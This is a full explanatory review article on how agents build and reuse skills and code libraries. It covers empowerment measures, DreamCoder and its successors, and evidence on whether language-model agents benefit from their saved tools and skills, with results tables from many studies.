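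The count can also include options that nobody knows how to use. Suppose a control panel has a million unlabeled buttons, each of which changes the world in a different way. The formula gives the person at the panel about 20 bits of empowerment, but they may be no closer to anything they want than someone with an ordinary light switch. A more realistic measure would count only the results that a person could work out how to bring about, but this is much harder to calculate.

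The argument is therefore strongest when the goal is far away, most goals need similar resources, and the agent understands what its options do. It is much weaker when the task is already known. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, combine the two cases by maximizing empowerment only over ways of acting that do well enough at a given goal:

max I(S′; A), subject to E[Q(s, A)] ≥ q

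Q(s, A) is the reward the agent can expect after choosing the actions A in state s, and q is the lowest average reward it will accept. Raising q rules out more ways of acting, so empowerment can only stay the same or fall. Suppose eight doors lead to eight different places, and only two are on the way to the agent's current task. An agent that must never waste a step can choose only between those two doors, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment instead of 3.

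If q is lower, the agent keeps more options but gives up some reward. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that this is worthwhile mainly when goals change often and unexpectedly, because an agent that has not fully committed can switch more easily. The carpenter who changes jobs every day has the same reason to accept a general layout.

### Skills learned before the task is known

An agent can also prepare by learning skills. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) studies methods in which an agent explores without any reward and learns a set of skills before it finds out its task. These methods maximize the mutual information between skills and states, so that different skills lead to different places and an observer who sees where the agent is can tell which skill it is using.

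Eysenbach and colleagues asked whether such a set could contain the best behavior for every task. They describe each behavior by the share of time it spends in each state. If the states are three rooms, each behavior is a point in a triangle. A behavior that always stays in one room is at a corner, and one that divides its time equally among the rooms is at the center. Walls and one-way doors may rule out some points, but the remaining ones still form a shape with straight edges and corners.

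The average reward is the sum of each room's reward times the share of time spent there. For any set of room rewards, at least one of the best behaviors is at a corner of the shape, and every corner is best for some set of rewards. A set of skills ready for every task would therefore need one skill for each corner.

The methods generally find only some of the corners, those as far as possible from the average of the chosen skills. After a certain number, further skills are copies of earlier ones. So the best behavior for some tasks can be missing from the set, however many skills the agent learns.

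The average of the skills is more useful as a starting point. Suppose the agent is penalized for any reward it still misses after learning its task, and for how far it had to move from its starting behavior. The second penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that if the task is the worst one possible, no starting point does better than the average of the learned skills.

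The three rooms show what this start gains and loses. Suppose the rewards are large enough that the agent must end up spending all its time in one room. The table gives the cost of changing its behavior, in bits:

| Starting behavior | Task in room A | Task in room B or C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal time in all three rooms | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 80% in room A and 10% in each of the others | 0.3 | 3.3 |

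The general start takes about 1.3 bits more than the specialized start when the task is in room A, but it avoids the 3.3 bits that the specialized start takes when the task is elsewhere. If the task were in room A more than about 58% of the time, the specialized start would take fewer bits on average. Preparing for the worst task, as in the theorem, is sensible when the agent knows nothing about the task weights but wasteful when it knows them well.

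The proof also assumes that the agent can change its behavior exactly as needed, and doesn't count the experience the agent would need to learn how. Some changes may be much harder for real agents than this measure indicates. Still, the two results together support a modest kind of generality, in which skills learned in advance can make a new task easier to learn but can't all be finished solutions.

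### Putting the generality in the library

An agent may be able to avoid some of the crowding by improving what it knows instead of its surroundings. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a Minecraft player in a forest, who might build a wooden fortress suited to the local terrain to get as much control as possible over the immediate surroundings. The fortress is useless if the player moves to a desert, but a player who learns building techniques and the properties of materials can make a shelter in either place.

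Zhou and colleagues therefore propose *representational empowerment*, which measures control over the agent's own library:

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

Z is the current library, ω is a sequence of changes to it, and Z′ is the library that results. The changes include combining two programs, replacing a detail, and turning several programs into a more general one. A library scores highly if the agent can turn it into many different libraries and predict what each change will do.

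They illustrate this with programs that play melodies. A library might contain one program that raises the pitch and another that lowers it. The agent could replace both with a single "move" program that takes the direction as an input. It could also combine a program for arpeggios, in which the notes of a chord sound one after another, with a program for repetition to play repeated arpeggios.

One enormous program that could produce any melody would score badly, because a small adjustment to it might change the melody completely and the agent would have little control over the result. The proposal therefore favors small parts that an agent can understand and recombine.

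An agent builds such a library before the task and adapts it after. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more work on building the library can reduce the work of adapting it. As with preparing a kitchen, this is worthwhile only if enough tasks follow. Representational empowerment doesn't guarantee that the library will help with those tasks, because it counts the libraries an agent could make, and many of those might be useless. To limit this, Zhou and colleagues consider adding a program only after it has helped with a task.

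### Control and the ability to adapt

A very high level of control can have its own drawback. Hadi's account of a 2026 seminar, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, describes a result by David Abel of Google DeepMind and his collaborators. They define *plasticity* as how much an agent's observations influence its later actions. Empowerment is the reverse, how much an agent's actions influence its later observations.

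Abel compares an agent and its environment to musicians improvising together. A violinist's empowerment is how much she affects what the others play, and her plasticity is how much they affect what she plays. If the violinist controls the whole performance, the others can't add anything unexpected for her to respond to.

The mathematics treats actions and observations as messages that travel in opposite directions. The total information exchanged is the sum of the information going each way, and it can't exceed a limit that depends on how many different actions and observations are possible and how long the exchange lasts. Therefore

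empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where m is that limit. An agent far below it can increase both. Only an agent close to it has to give up some of one to get more of the other, so the result doesn't show that every useful tool makes its owner less adaptable. It does show that no agent can have the maximum of both.

An agent that expects unfamiliar tasks needs some of each, because it has to notice what is different about a task and be able to act on that difference. But plasticity as Abel defines it includes any response to an observation, even a harmful one, and neither quantity depends on the agent's goals. Hadi also notes that the framework leaves out the internal models that let an agent predict what will happen before it acts.

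At the seminar, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observed that many animals begin life with high plasticity and little empowerment, then gradually trade plasticity for empowerment. She suggested that children may seek increases in empowerment rather than a high level of it. Once they have mastered a toy, they get bored and look for another one.

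## How can a program find pieces worth reusing?

A program can solve many problems, look for code that recurs in the solutions, and store that code as a new building block. Researchers call this *library learning*. The program can choose the pieces without being told which will be reusable, by looking for the ones that make its collection of solutions shorter. Momennejad and Raileanu propose a similar rule for open-ended systems, but library learning is older and has been tested in many more experiments.

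### DreamCoder's cycle

The best-known system of this kind is *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It starts with a few basic functions and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, each defined by a handful of examples. In a text-editing task, one example might be changing "Alan Turing" to "A.T.", and DreamCoder has to find a program that would also change "Grace Hopper" to "G.H." DreamCoder then repeats three phases.

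In the *wake* phase, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network uses each task's examples to estimate which functions the solution is likely to need, and DreamCoder tries the most probable programs first. It keeps up to five solutions for each task.

In the *abstraction* phase, DreamCoder looks for code that the solutions share. Two programs can do similar things and still look different, so it first rewrites each solution in many equivalent ways. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts one from each. Written with only the most basic functions, each program mixes its arithmetic in with many other steps. After rewriting, both contain the same function, which applies an operation to each item in a list. Programmers call this function *map*. There are about 10^14 ways to rewrite these two programs. Listing them would take centuries,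 but DreamCoder can represent them all compactly within minutes.

In the *dreaming* phase, DreamCoder trains the neural network. A hundred tasks are too few for this, so DreamCoder combines functions from its library at random and uses the resulting programs to make up new tasks, which it then solves. Half of the network's training examples come from these invented tasks and half from real ones. As the library improves, the invented tasks become more varied. The better-trained network solves more real tasks in the next wake phase, which gives the abstraction phase more solutions to compare.

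### Why compression favors reuse

DreamCoder adds pieces to the library as long as they reduce a total, which *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives in a simple form:

total length = length(L) + Σₜ length(solution to t | L)

L is the library, and the sum runs over the tasks solved so far, with each solution written using the library's functions. The first term penalizes storing everything, and the second favors pieces that the solutions can use. DreamCoder calculates length from probabilities, so a function that solutions use often counts as shorter, but counting symbols shows the principle.

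Suppose a piece of 12 symbols appears n times in the solutions. Writing it out each time takes 12n symbols. If the library stores it once, each use needs only a call of 3 symbols, and the total is 12 + 3n. The saving is

12n − (12 + 3n) = 9n − 12

| Uses | Symbols without the library | Symbols with the library | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | −3 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 60 | 27 | 33 |

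Storing a piece that appears only once makes the collection longer. Every further use saves 9 symbols. Reuse isn't an explicit part of the objective, but a stored piece can shorten the total only if it is reused.

Like compression progress, this is a case of the cost-saving formula. Each use is a task of weight one, cost is measured in symbols, and keeping the piece costs k(a) = 12 symbols.

As with the ladder and the bracket, a piece with fewer uses can have the larger total. A 40-symbol piece with the same 3-symbol call saves 2 × 37 − 40 = 34 symbols in two uses, one more than the 12-symbol piece saves in five.

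Shorter solutions are also easier to find. Ellis and colleagues point out that the difficulty of a search grows roughly as b^d, where b is the number of likely functions at each step and d is the length of the program. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list takes 5 function calls with the learned library and 32 with the original functions. If the original language offered 10 likely functions at each step, a search for the long version might have to try 10^32 programs. If the library added 20 more, a search for the short version would have to try 30^5, or about 24 million.

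Each stored function therefore makes every search slightly wider, even for tasks that don't need it. This is another form of the loss from generality. The neural network reduces this loss by ruling out functions that are unlikely to help.

### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. In list processing, it built about 20 new functions, many of them from earlier ones. It first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and then used that function to find the nth largest. Finally, it sorted the list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on.

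DreamCoder trained on 128 computer-generated text-editing tasks and was then tested on 108 problems from a 2017 programming competition. It solved 3.7% of them within 10 minutes each before learning and 79.6% afterward, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. The best program in the competition had solved 82.4% with an hour and eight processors for each problem. With the same time and processors, DreamCoder solved 84.3%. It used one learned library for all the problems, whereas the competition supplied a different set of hand-written functions for each.

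In two other domains, drawing pictures and building towers of blocks, DreamCoder solved nearly 100% of the tasks held back from training. No alternative method solved more than 60%. One alternative stored whole solutions for reuse without looking for shared parts. DreamCoder did better than that method in every domain, which suggests that the benefit came from finding the right pieces and not just from remembering past work.

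The physics experiment comes closest to meeting the definition of interestingness. DreamCoder received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, plus basic arithmetic and functions for handling lists. After eight cycles it had found 93% of them. It first built the operations of vector algebra, then a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Physicists already knew all of this, so the pieces were new only to DreamCoder. DreamCoder had also practiced on the laws counted in the 93%, so that figure doesn't show how well the library would work on other laws.

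Libraries with more layers of functions that call other learned functions tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.79). But the numbers of layers and solved tasks both grow during training, so this is only weak evidence that the layers were the cause.

### Faster searches and readable names

DreamCoder needed a great deal of computing time, partly because it considered so many ways to rewrite each program. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much faster method called Stitch. It starts with a blank that matches any code and fills in the details one at a time. The pattern "3 + blank" might match in many places, and the more detailed "3 + (blank × blank)" in fewer.

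Filling in a blank in a pattern never makes it match in new places, so Stitch can calculate an upper limit on what any completed version of the pattern could save. If that limit is below the saving from the best piece found so far, Stitch drops the pattern and every more complete version of it.

On records of DreamCoder's runs, Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, used about a hundredth of the memory, and usually compressed the programs at least as well. But Stitch compares code as written, so it can miss that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number. Other methods group equivalent programs before looking for shared parts. For example, *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) merges equivalent analyses of the same chord progression.

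LILO combines Stitch with a language model. Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, had the model write candidate solutions, used a DreamCoder-style search to find more, and let Stitch extract the common pieces. Stitch gives these pieces names like "fn_42", so a language model then wrote a readable name and description for each. One piece that matched a, e, i, o or u became "vowel_regex". The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks that each method solved, averaged over three runs:

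| Method | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, library without names | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, library with names | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO (language model, search and named library) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

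LILO did best in all three domains, but its library added less than one percentage point in the first two, compared with the same language model and search without a library. In drawing, the library added 11 points, but LILO's results there varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 22 points), so three runs are too few to be confident of the gain.

Without the additional search, the library made the language model perform worse, especially when the pieces had no names. The total length doesn't measure how hard a piece is to understand, so a piece can shorten the code and still be hard to use.

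### Five uses or five tasks?

Compression measures how often a piece is used, but the definition is about how many different tasks it is useful for. A 12-symbol piece saves 33 symbols whether it appears five times in one program or once in each of five programs. In the second case, it has probably been useful in more situations.

Stitch follows DreamCoder in discarding any piece that is useful only in programs for a single task. Bowers and colleagues explain that this prevents overfitting, where a library suits the peculiarities of past problems but helps little with new ones. The objective itself doesn't require breadth, and this rule requires only that a piece be useful for at least two tasks.

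Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, use a simpler score for a piece h:

score(h) = size(h) × number of programs that contain h

The piece used five times in one program now scores 12, and the piece used once in each of five programs scores 60. But the five programs might draw polygons with five, six, seven, eight and nine sides. Counting those as five tasks is like counting each color of cabinet as a separate task.

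Good compression of ordinary code can also come with little reuse. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Librarian, which uses a language model to rewrite Python programs around a shared library. For each small group of programs, it generates eight rewrites and keeps the one with the shortest description among those that pass at least as many tests as the original. Description length depends on how predictable the code is to a second language model, so very short but strange code isn't automatically chosen.

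Librarian reduced the description length by 47% on collections of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems. Programs used each library function about five times on average, but 38% of the functions were used only once. By the arithmetic above, the library should not include those functions. One likely reason it does is that Librarian compares whole rewrites, so it can keep a useless function along with several good ones. Kovačič and colleagues acknowledge that compression "may not be correlated with reuse".

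### Problems not yet solved

A library can also compress past solutions very well but be useless for new tasks. The usual check is to split the tasks into two groups, build the library from one, and measure how much it helps with the other, where pieces that fit only the old solutions won't help.

Bowers and colleagues did this with eight sets of 250 programs for drawing objects or building structures from blocks. Stitch learned at most ten pieces from 80% of each set, and the researchers then rewrote the remaining 20% with those pieces. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows how many times shorter the programs became in four of the sets:

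| Programs | Used to build the library | Held out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuts and bolts | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Houses | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Bridges | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Castles | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Almost all the compression carried over, with the largest loss for bridges. Grand and colleagues also tested directly whether the libraries helped solve tasks, since shorter programs don't guarantee this. They froze each finished library and ran the same search with it, without a language model. With only the starting functions, the search solved 22% of the text-editing tasks and 1% of the drawing tasks. DreamCoder's library raised these figures to 42% and 31%, and LILO's to 64% and 41%. Kovačič and colleagues also found that choosing libraries by description length helped with new problems. Their method solved 70% of simple drawing tasks, compared with 49% for ReGAL, an earlier method.

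These results are good evidence that compression finds pieces that are useful for new tasks, at least when the new tasks resemble the old ones. Random splits guarantee this resemblance because both groups come from the same task distribution. DreamCoder's text-editing test was somewhat harder because the practice tasks and the competition problems came from different sources.

Hernandez Cano and colleagues studied what happens when the tasks follow a changing pattern. They distinguish *retrospective* compression, which shortens the solutions seen so far, from *prospective* compression, which aims to shorten future solutions as well. A prospective learner would choose the set of pieces H that maximizes

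E[Σₕ size(h) × number of programs in P* that contain h]

where P* is the full set of past and future solutions, and E is the average over what the learner expects those solutions to be.

In two experiments with 30 people each, participants built black-and-white patterns from a few basic shapes and could save any intermediate result as a helper for later. In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one. Looking back worked well here, and both the participants and a retrospective algorithm chose helpers close to the best possible.

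In the second, the patterns came in groups of four, and each group used a hidden component in the same four ways. Someone who noticed this could expect a new component to appear three more times, and so save it the first time it appeared. People's helpers compressed the full series better than those of the retrospective algorithm or the language model GPT-5.2.

This suggests that people choose pieces partly for the problems they expect. But the researchers pooled the participants' choices by taking the helpers saved most often, which removed many individual mistakes, so a typical participant may have done less well than the group. The researchers also didn't build a program that predicts future tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a machine could use the prospective formula.

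A library made by compressing past solutions is also limited by which solutions the system happened to find. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead looks for a library in which every task has a solution, even if no one has found it yet.

### When shorter programs take more work

In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure a library almost entirely by what others can do with it. In their benchmark, an AI agent designs a library from a description and two or three sample problems. One library, for example, reads the options a user types after a command. Three other agents then use the library to write programs. The benchmark has 15 kinds of library and 242 problems, or about 16 per library, so the designer hasn't seen most of the problems.

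Each program's score is q² × ρ, where q is the share of tests it passes and ρ compares its size and complexity with an expert's solution. A program that passes every test and is 1.5 times as large as the expert's scores 0.67, while one that matches the expert's size but passes only 80% of the tests scores 0.64. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, and the average cost of writing one program:

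| Library | Score | Cost per program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | $0.174 |
| Established library written by people | 46.6 | $0.240 |
| None | 34.4 | $0.098 |
| Designed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | $0.175 |

DeepSeek's libraries were worse than no library, so stored pieces can have negative value even before counting the resources used to make them. Orlanski and colleagues also examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than the expert's version. In 64% of these cases, the library had roughly the right function, but that function was too rigid or took too much code to use. The library lacked a needed capability in only 14%. A designer who had seen two or three problems could often guess which functions would be needed, but not how they would have to vary.

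The cost column is harder to reconcile with the idea that good libraries save resources. Programs passed about 85% of the tests with or without a library, but cost the least to write without one. With Opus's libraries, each program cost about 78% more to write, possibly because the agents had to read the documentation and learn how to use the functions. These libraries have positive value if c(t | L) is the length of the finished program, but negative value if it is the money spent on writing it.

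Shorter programs might make up the difference by being easier to change later, but the benchmark doesn't measure maintenance. DreamCoder generally found shorter programs faster, so compressing its code also reduced the work of finding programs. A language model can write a long program quickly, so compression may save it much less work.

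## Do language-model agents reuse what they make?

Language-model agents can save and reuse the tools and skills they make, but most of what they save never helps with another task. When an agent with a library of saved tools and skills does better than one without, the cause is often something else, such as extra computation. The best evidence for useful libraries comes from game-like worlds, where many tasks share the same steps.

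An agent can *store* a tool, *retrieve* it, *use* it, and do better *because of* it. Each of these can happen without the next. The agent may retrieve a tool and ignore it, or use it on a task that would have gone just as well without it. The cost-saving formula credits an artifact only when the agent does better because of it, and breadth requires this to happen on many different tasks.

### Voyager's skill library

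*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 wrote a program for a task, saw what happened in the game, and revised the program for up to four rounds. A second copy of GPT-4 then checked whether the task was done. If it was, Voyager saved the program with a short description. For each later task, Voyager searched the descriptions and put the five most relevant programs in GPT-4's prompt. New programs could call old ones, and Voyager also prompted GPT-4 to write generic, reusable functions.

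Removing the library made little difference at first. Voyager needed 6 rounds of prompting to make a wooden tool and 11 to make a stone one, compared with 7 and 9 without the library. An iron tool took 21 rounds with the library and 29 without. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without it. Without the library, it also tended to stop finding new items in the later stages. Other parts of the system also mattered. Voyager found 93% fewer items when tasks came in random order and 73% fewer without the check for success.

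A better test of reuse came when the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. They also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had not written any of the programs. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts. Each agent had three attempts at each task, and all three succeeded unless the table says otherwise:

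| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | Never | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | Never | Never | Never | Never |

With the library, Voyager needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds, and AutoGPT succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts instead of none. This is good evidence that the programs themselves were useful, although each task was attempted only three times. The new tasks also came from the same game, where making almost anything starts with the same few materials.

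The table leaves out the rounds needed to build the library. If building it took 160 rounds, the length of the main experiments, and the library saves an average of about 11 rounds per task, it would take about 15 tasks to save as many rounds as were used to build it.

Momennejad and Raileanu argue that this kind of reuse is closer to recall than to recombination, because an agent can replay a skill in a similar situation without breaking it into parts that would work in a very different one. Voyager does more than replay skills, because its programs can call each other. But it has nothing like DreamCoder's compression, which favored a small set of general parts.

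### 20,000 lemmas and one reuse

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. It stores *lemmas*, smaller results that may help to prove larger ones. One part of the system writes proofs, while another proves new lemmas and revises old ones.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched LEGO-Prover's published records for lemmas that appeared word for word in the solutions to two different problems. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were in the prompts for its successful attempts, and exactly one appeared in two solutions. Searching for lemma names alone, which would catch small changes in wording, raised the count to six. No lemma or name appeared in three solutions.

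They also studied TroVE, which answers each mathematics question by writing 15 Python programs and taking the most common answer. It writes five programs using functions from a library, five while trying to create new functions for the library, and five without the library. Over 3,201 test questions, TroVE added 15 functions to its libraries. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice).

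TroVE and LEGO-Prover were both reported to be more accurate than simpler methods, so something other than reuse had to explain the gains. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned off TroVE's library but still let it write 15 programs, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, significantly in two, so TroVE's gain probably came from trying many times and taking a vote. They suspected LEGO-Prover benefited from retrying failed steps. A version that couldn't share anything between problems solved only one fewer than the original, but this test used 12 problems and two runs.

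Searching for exact copies could miss looser kinds of reuse, such as an example in the original paper, *LEGO-Prover* (2023), where one stored lemma served as a model for writing another. In a second study, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) measured how much of a lemma's text would have to change for it to fit inside a solution. Retrieved lemmas resembled the system's solutions more closely than lemmas it had stored but not retrieved, so it did seem to use some of them. But retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble the solutions to two problems. They were apparently too specific to help more than once.

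The second study also compared costs. LEGO-Prover used about 6 times as much computing per attempt as a simple method that repeatedly asks the model for a proof, and about 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The larger models attempted only part of the test set because of the expense:

| Model | Simple method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing cost |
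| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

LEGO-Prover beat the simple method on two of the three models when both made the same number of attempts, but it had no clear advantage on any of them when both used the same amount of computation.

These studies don't show that language models can't build useful libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that the questions TroVE answered may be too varied for reuse to help, and that Python's standard libraries may already contain any functions those questions share. The models tested were also much weaker than current ones.

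### Newer agents do use their tools again

More recent models reuse their tools much more often, but this doesn't always help. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two sets of office tasks, one in a simulated software company and the other in banking, consulting and law. The agents worked through a *shell*, a text interface for running commands. In one version, they also had a folder for keeping tools from task to task, and the prompt encouraged them to reuse these tools.

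| Model and tasks | Tools created | Used in a later task | Score with the folder | Score with the shell alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, software company | 21 | 12 | 67.1% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.5, software company | 12 | 6 | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Opus 4.8, professional work | 32 | 14 | 46.9% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.5, professional work | 10 | 10 | 45.9% | 44.6% |

Together, the agents used 42 of their 75 tools in a later task, but the folder did not detectably improve their scores. Even on tasks where agents ran their own tools, average scores were within one percentage point of those for the shell alone. In three of the four cases, the agents with a folder also processed more *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5's reused tools failed more often than commands it wrote from scratch. The tools did make the agents' commands shorter.

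Many tools are useful only within the task that prompted them. In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol created 776 program files while working on computer tasks and ran only 192 of them (24.7%) more than once. One tool combined a folder of images into a single picture so the agent could look for medical records without opening each file. Like the custom bracket, such a tool can be worth making even if the agent never needs it again. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) deliberately has an agent write specialized tools for each software problem.

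Agents also ignore their own work even when they know about it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents chains of programming tasks and repeatedly showed them lists of functions they had written earlier in the chain. Reuse of these functions fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between the second task and the last in every setup, and more chains came to contain rewritten versions of existing code. The agents kept finding their earlier functions, so poor retrieval doesn't explain the decline.

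Some agents improve by rewriting their own software, and *SelfSearch* (2026) found that the tools from one such process varied widely in how often they were used on new tasks. On three sets of coding and computer tasks, an agent based on a GPT model used a new tool for replacing exact text in 76.6% of tasks and a tool for viewing selected lines in 38.7%. It used a text-search tool in 7.8%, a tool for viewing selected characters in 0.4%, and a tool for reading records of earlier runs in none. These figures count any use of a tool, whether or not it worked, so they don't show how much each tool improved the results.

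### Does retrieving a skill help?

Agents don't always open the right skills, even when a search finds them. *SkillFlow* (2025) reports a use rate of 69.2% when researchers supplied the skills already known to fit each task. Because agents may not use the skills they retrieve, the system described in *Learning by Doing* (2026) records use separately from retrieval. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) counts a tool as reused only if it existed before the task began, and it separates reuse in passed tasks from reuse in failed ones. Reuse in a passed task doesn't show that the tool caused the success, because the agent might have passed without it.

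Comparing tasks where an agent retrieved a skill with tasks where it didn't can be a misleading way to test whether skills help. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models a small library of existing skills and ran every task both with and without it. On one set of 80 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the rest, but the tasks where it retrieved skills were easier to begin with. On those easier tasks, it scored 9.1 points lower with the library than without it.

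Comparing results on the same tasks is better, but it can still mislead if researchers include only tasks where the agent retrieved a skill. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with coin flips. Suppose skills have no effect, and an agent succeeds on half its runs by luck. If it happens to retrieve skills only in the lucky runs, every run with retrieval succeeds. Separate runs of the same tasks without the library succeed half the time, so the useless library seems to add 50 percentage points. It is safer to compare all the tasks with and without the library, including those where the agent never opened it.

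A relevant skill may not help an agent if it isn't the correct one for the task. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested 199 tasks and found a success rate of 81.4% with no skill, 83.4% with the correct skill and 78.4% with the next most relevant one. The drop with the next most relevant skill was not statistically significant. That skill usually left the result unchanged and added cost. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), however, found that a related skill can sometimes help, and that the correct one doesn't guarantee success.

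*EconSkills* (2026) provides more direct evidence about breadth. It tested web agents on 360 tasks involving economic data. On the 150 tasks from the same families as the skills, retrieving five skills raised success from 44.0% to 48.0%. On the other 210, it lowered success from 16.7% to 14.3%, so the overall rate barely changed, from 28.1% to 28.3%. When the prompt contained all the skills, success fell to 11.4% because the unneeded skills interfered with the work itself.

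### The same budget without a library

A library takes computing that an agent could otherwise spend on the task. In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), agents extracted common routines from earlier web tasks and used them on later ones. This raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, by 51.1% relative to the original agent. On another benchmark, the method's advantage grew from 8.9 to 14.0 percentage points as the test tasks became less like the earlier ones, which may mean that the routines were fairly general.

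Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested this method again with newer models. They also tested Agent Skill Induction, which stores Python functions, and ReasoningBank, which stores strategies learned from successes and failures. Their comparison agent had no library, but could take 15 steps on each task instead of 10. They also removed repeated text from the web pages it read. Each agent attempted 655 WebArena tasks three times with each model. The table shows average success rates, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets:

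| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No library, 15 steps | 44.8% (74) | 32.7% (90) | 42.1% (96) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99) | 27.0% (89) | 38.0% (115) |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107) | 29.0% (100) | 40.2% (126) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83) | 24.6% (81) | 37.0% (102) |

The agent without a library did best with every model. The budgets were only roughly equal, but with two of the models this agent usually used fewer tokens too. Its extra steps explain most of its advantage over the other agents, but not why the libraries failed to help. With Gemini, even a plain agent limited to 10 steps succeeded on about 41.4% of tasks, slightly more than any agent with a library.

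Creating and retrieving a library's contents takes computation. Putting those contents in the prompt takes more, since the model has to process them again at every step. Stored functions can also stop working when a web page reloads and its buttons get new identification numbers. An agent that looks at the page before each action can adjust to the change.

The results were closer on office-software tasks, where the plain agent tied with ReasoningBank at 55.6%. Hajimiri and colleagues note that their tasks rarely require information from earlier ones, so a library might be more useful for tasks that do. Libraries built before the agent starts work need a different comparison, because the work of building them can be spread over many later tasks. The gains reported in 2024 may have been real for the models of that time, which needed more help with planning and navigation.

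### Which libraries help?

Agents can benefit a lot from good skills that people have written. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills prepared by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. In three of the combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills before starting each task:

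| Agent | Change with skills written by people | Change with skills the agent wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing skills that they needed for the task itself, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. Asking for a skill isn't enough to produce a good one. The experiment didn't test reuse across tasks, because each agent wrote skills for the task it was about to do. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found a similar problem with skills written for whole families of tasks, which brought no significant improvement on 56 data-science tasks. A control prompt of the same length did about as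 well.

Skills based on experience have a better record. In *MIRIX-2.0* (2026), stored procedures raised success on held-out tasks by 7.0 and 7.5 points in two comparisons with agents that had no memory. With GPT-6 Luna, successful attempts took 13.2 steps with memory and 14.2 without, though the agents didn't necessarily succeed at the same tasks. On simulated shopping tasks, the agent with memory was more successful but took slightly more steps. The step counts also leave out the computing needed to build the memory.

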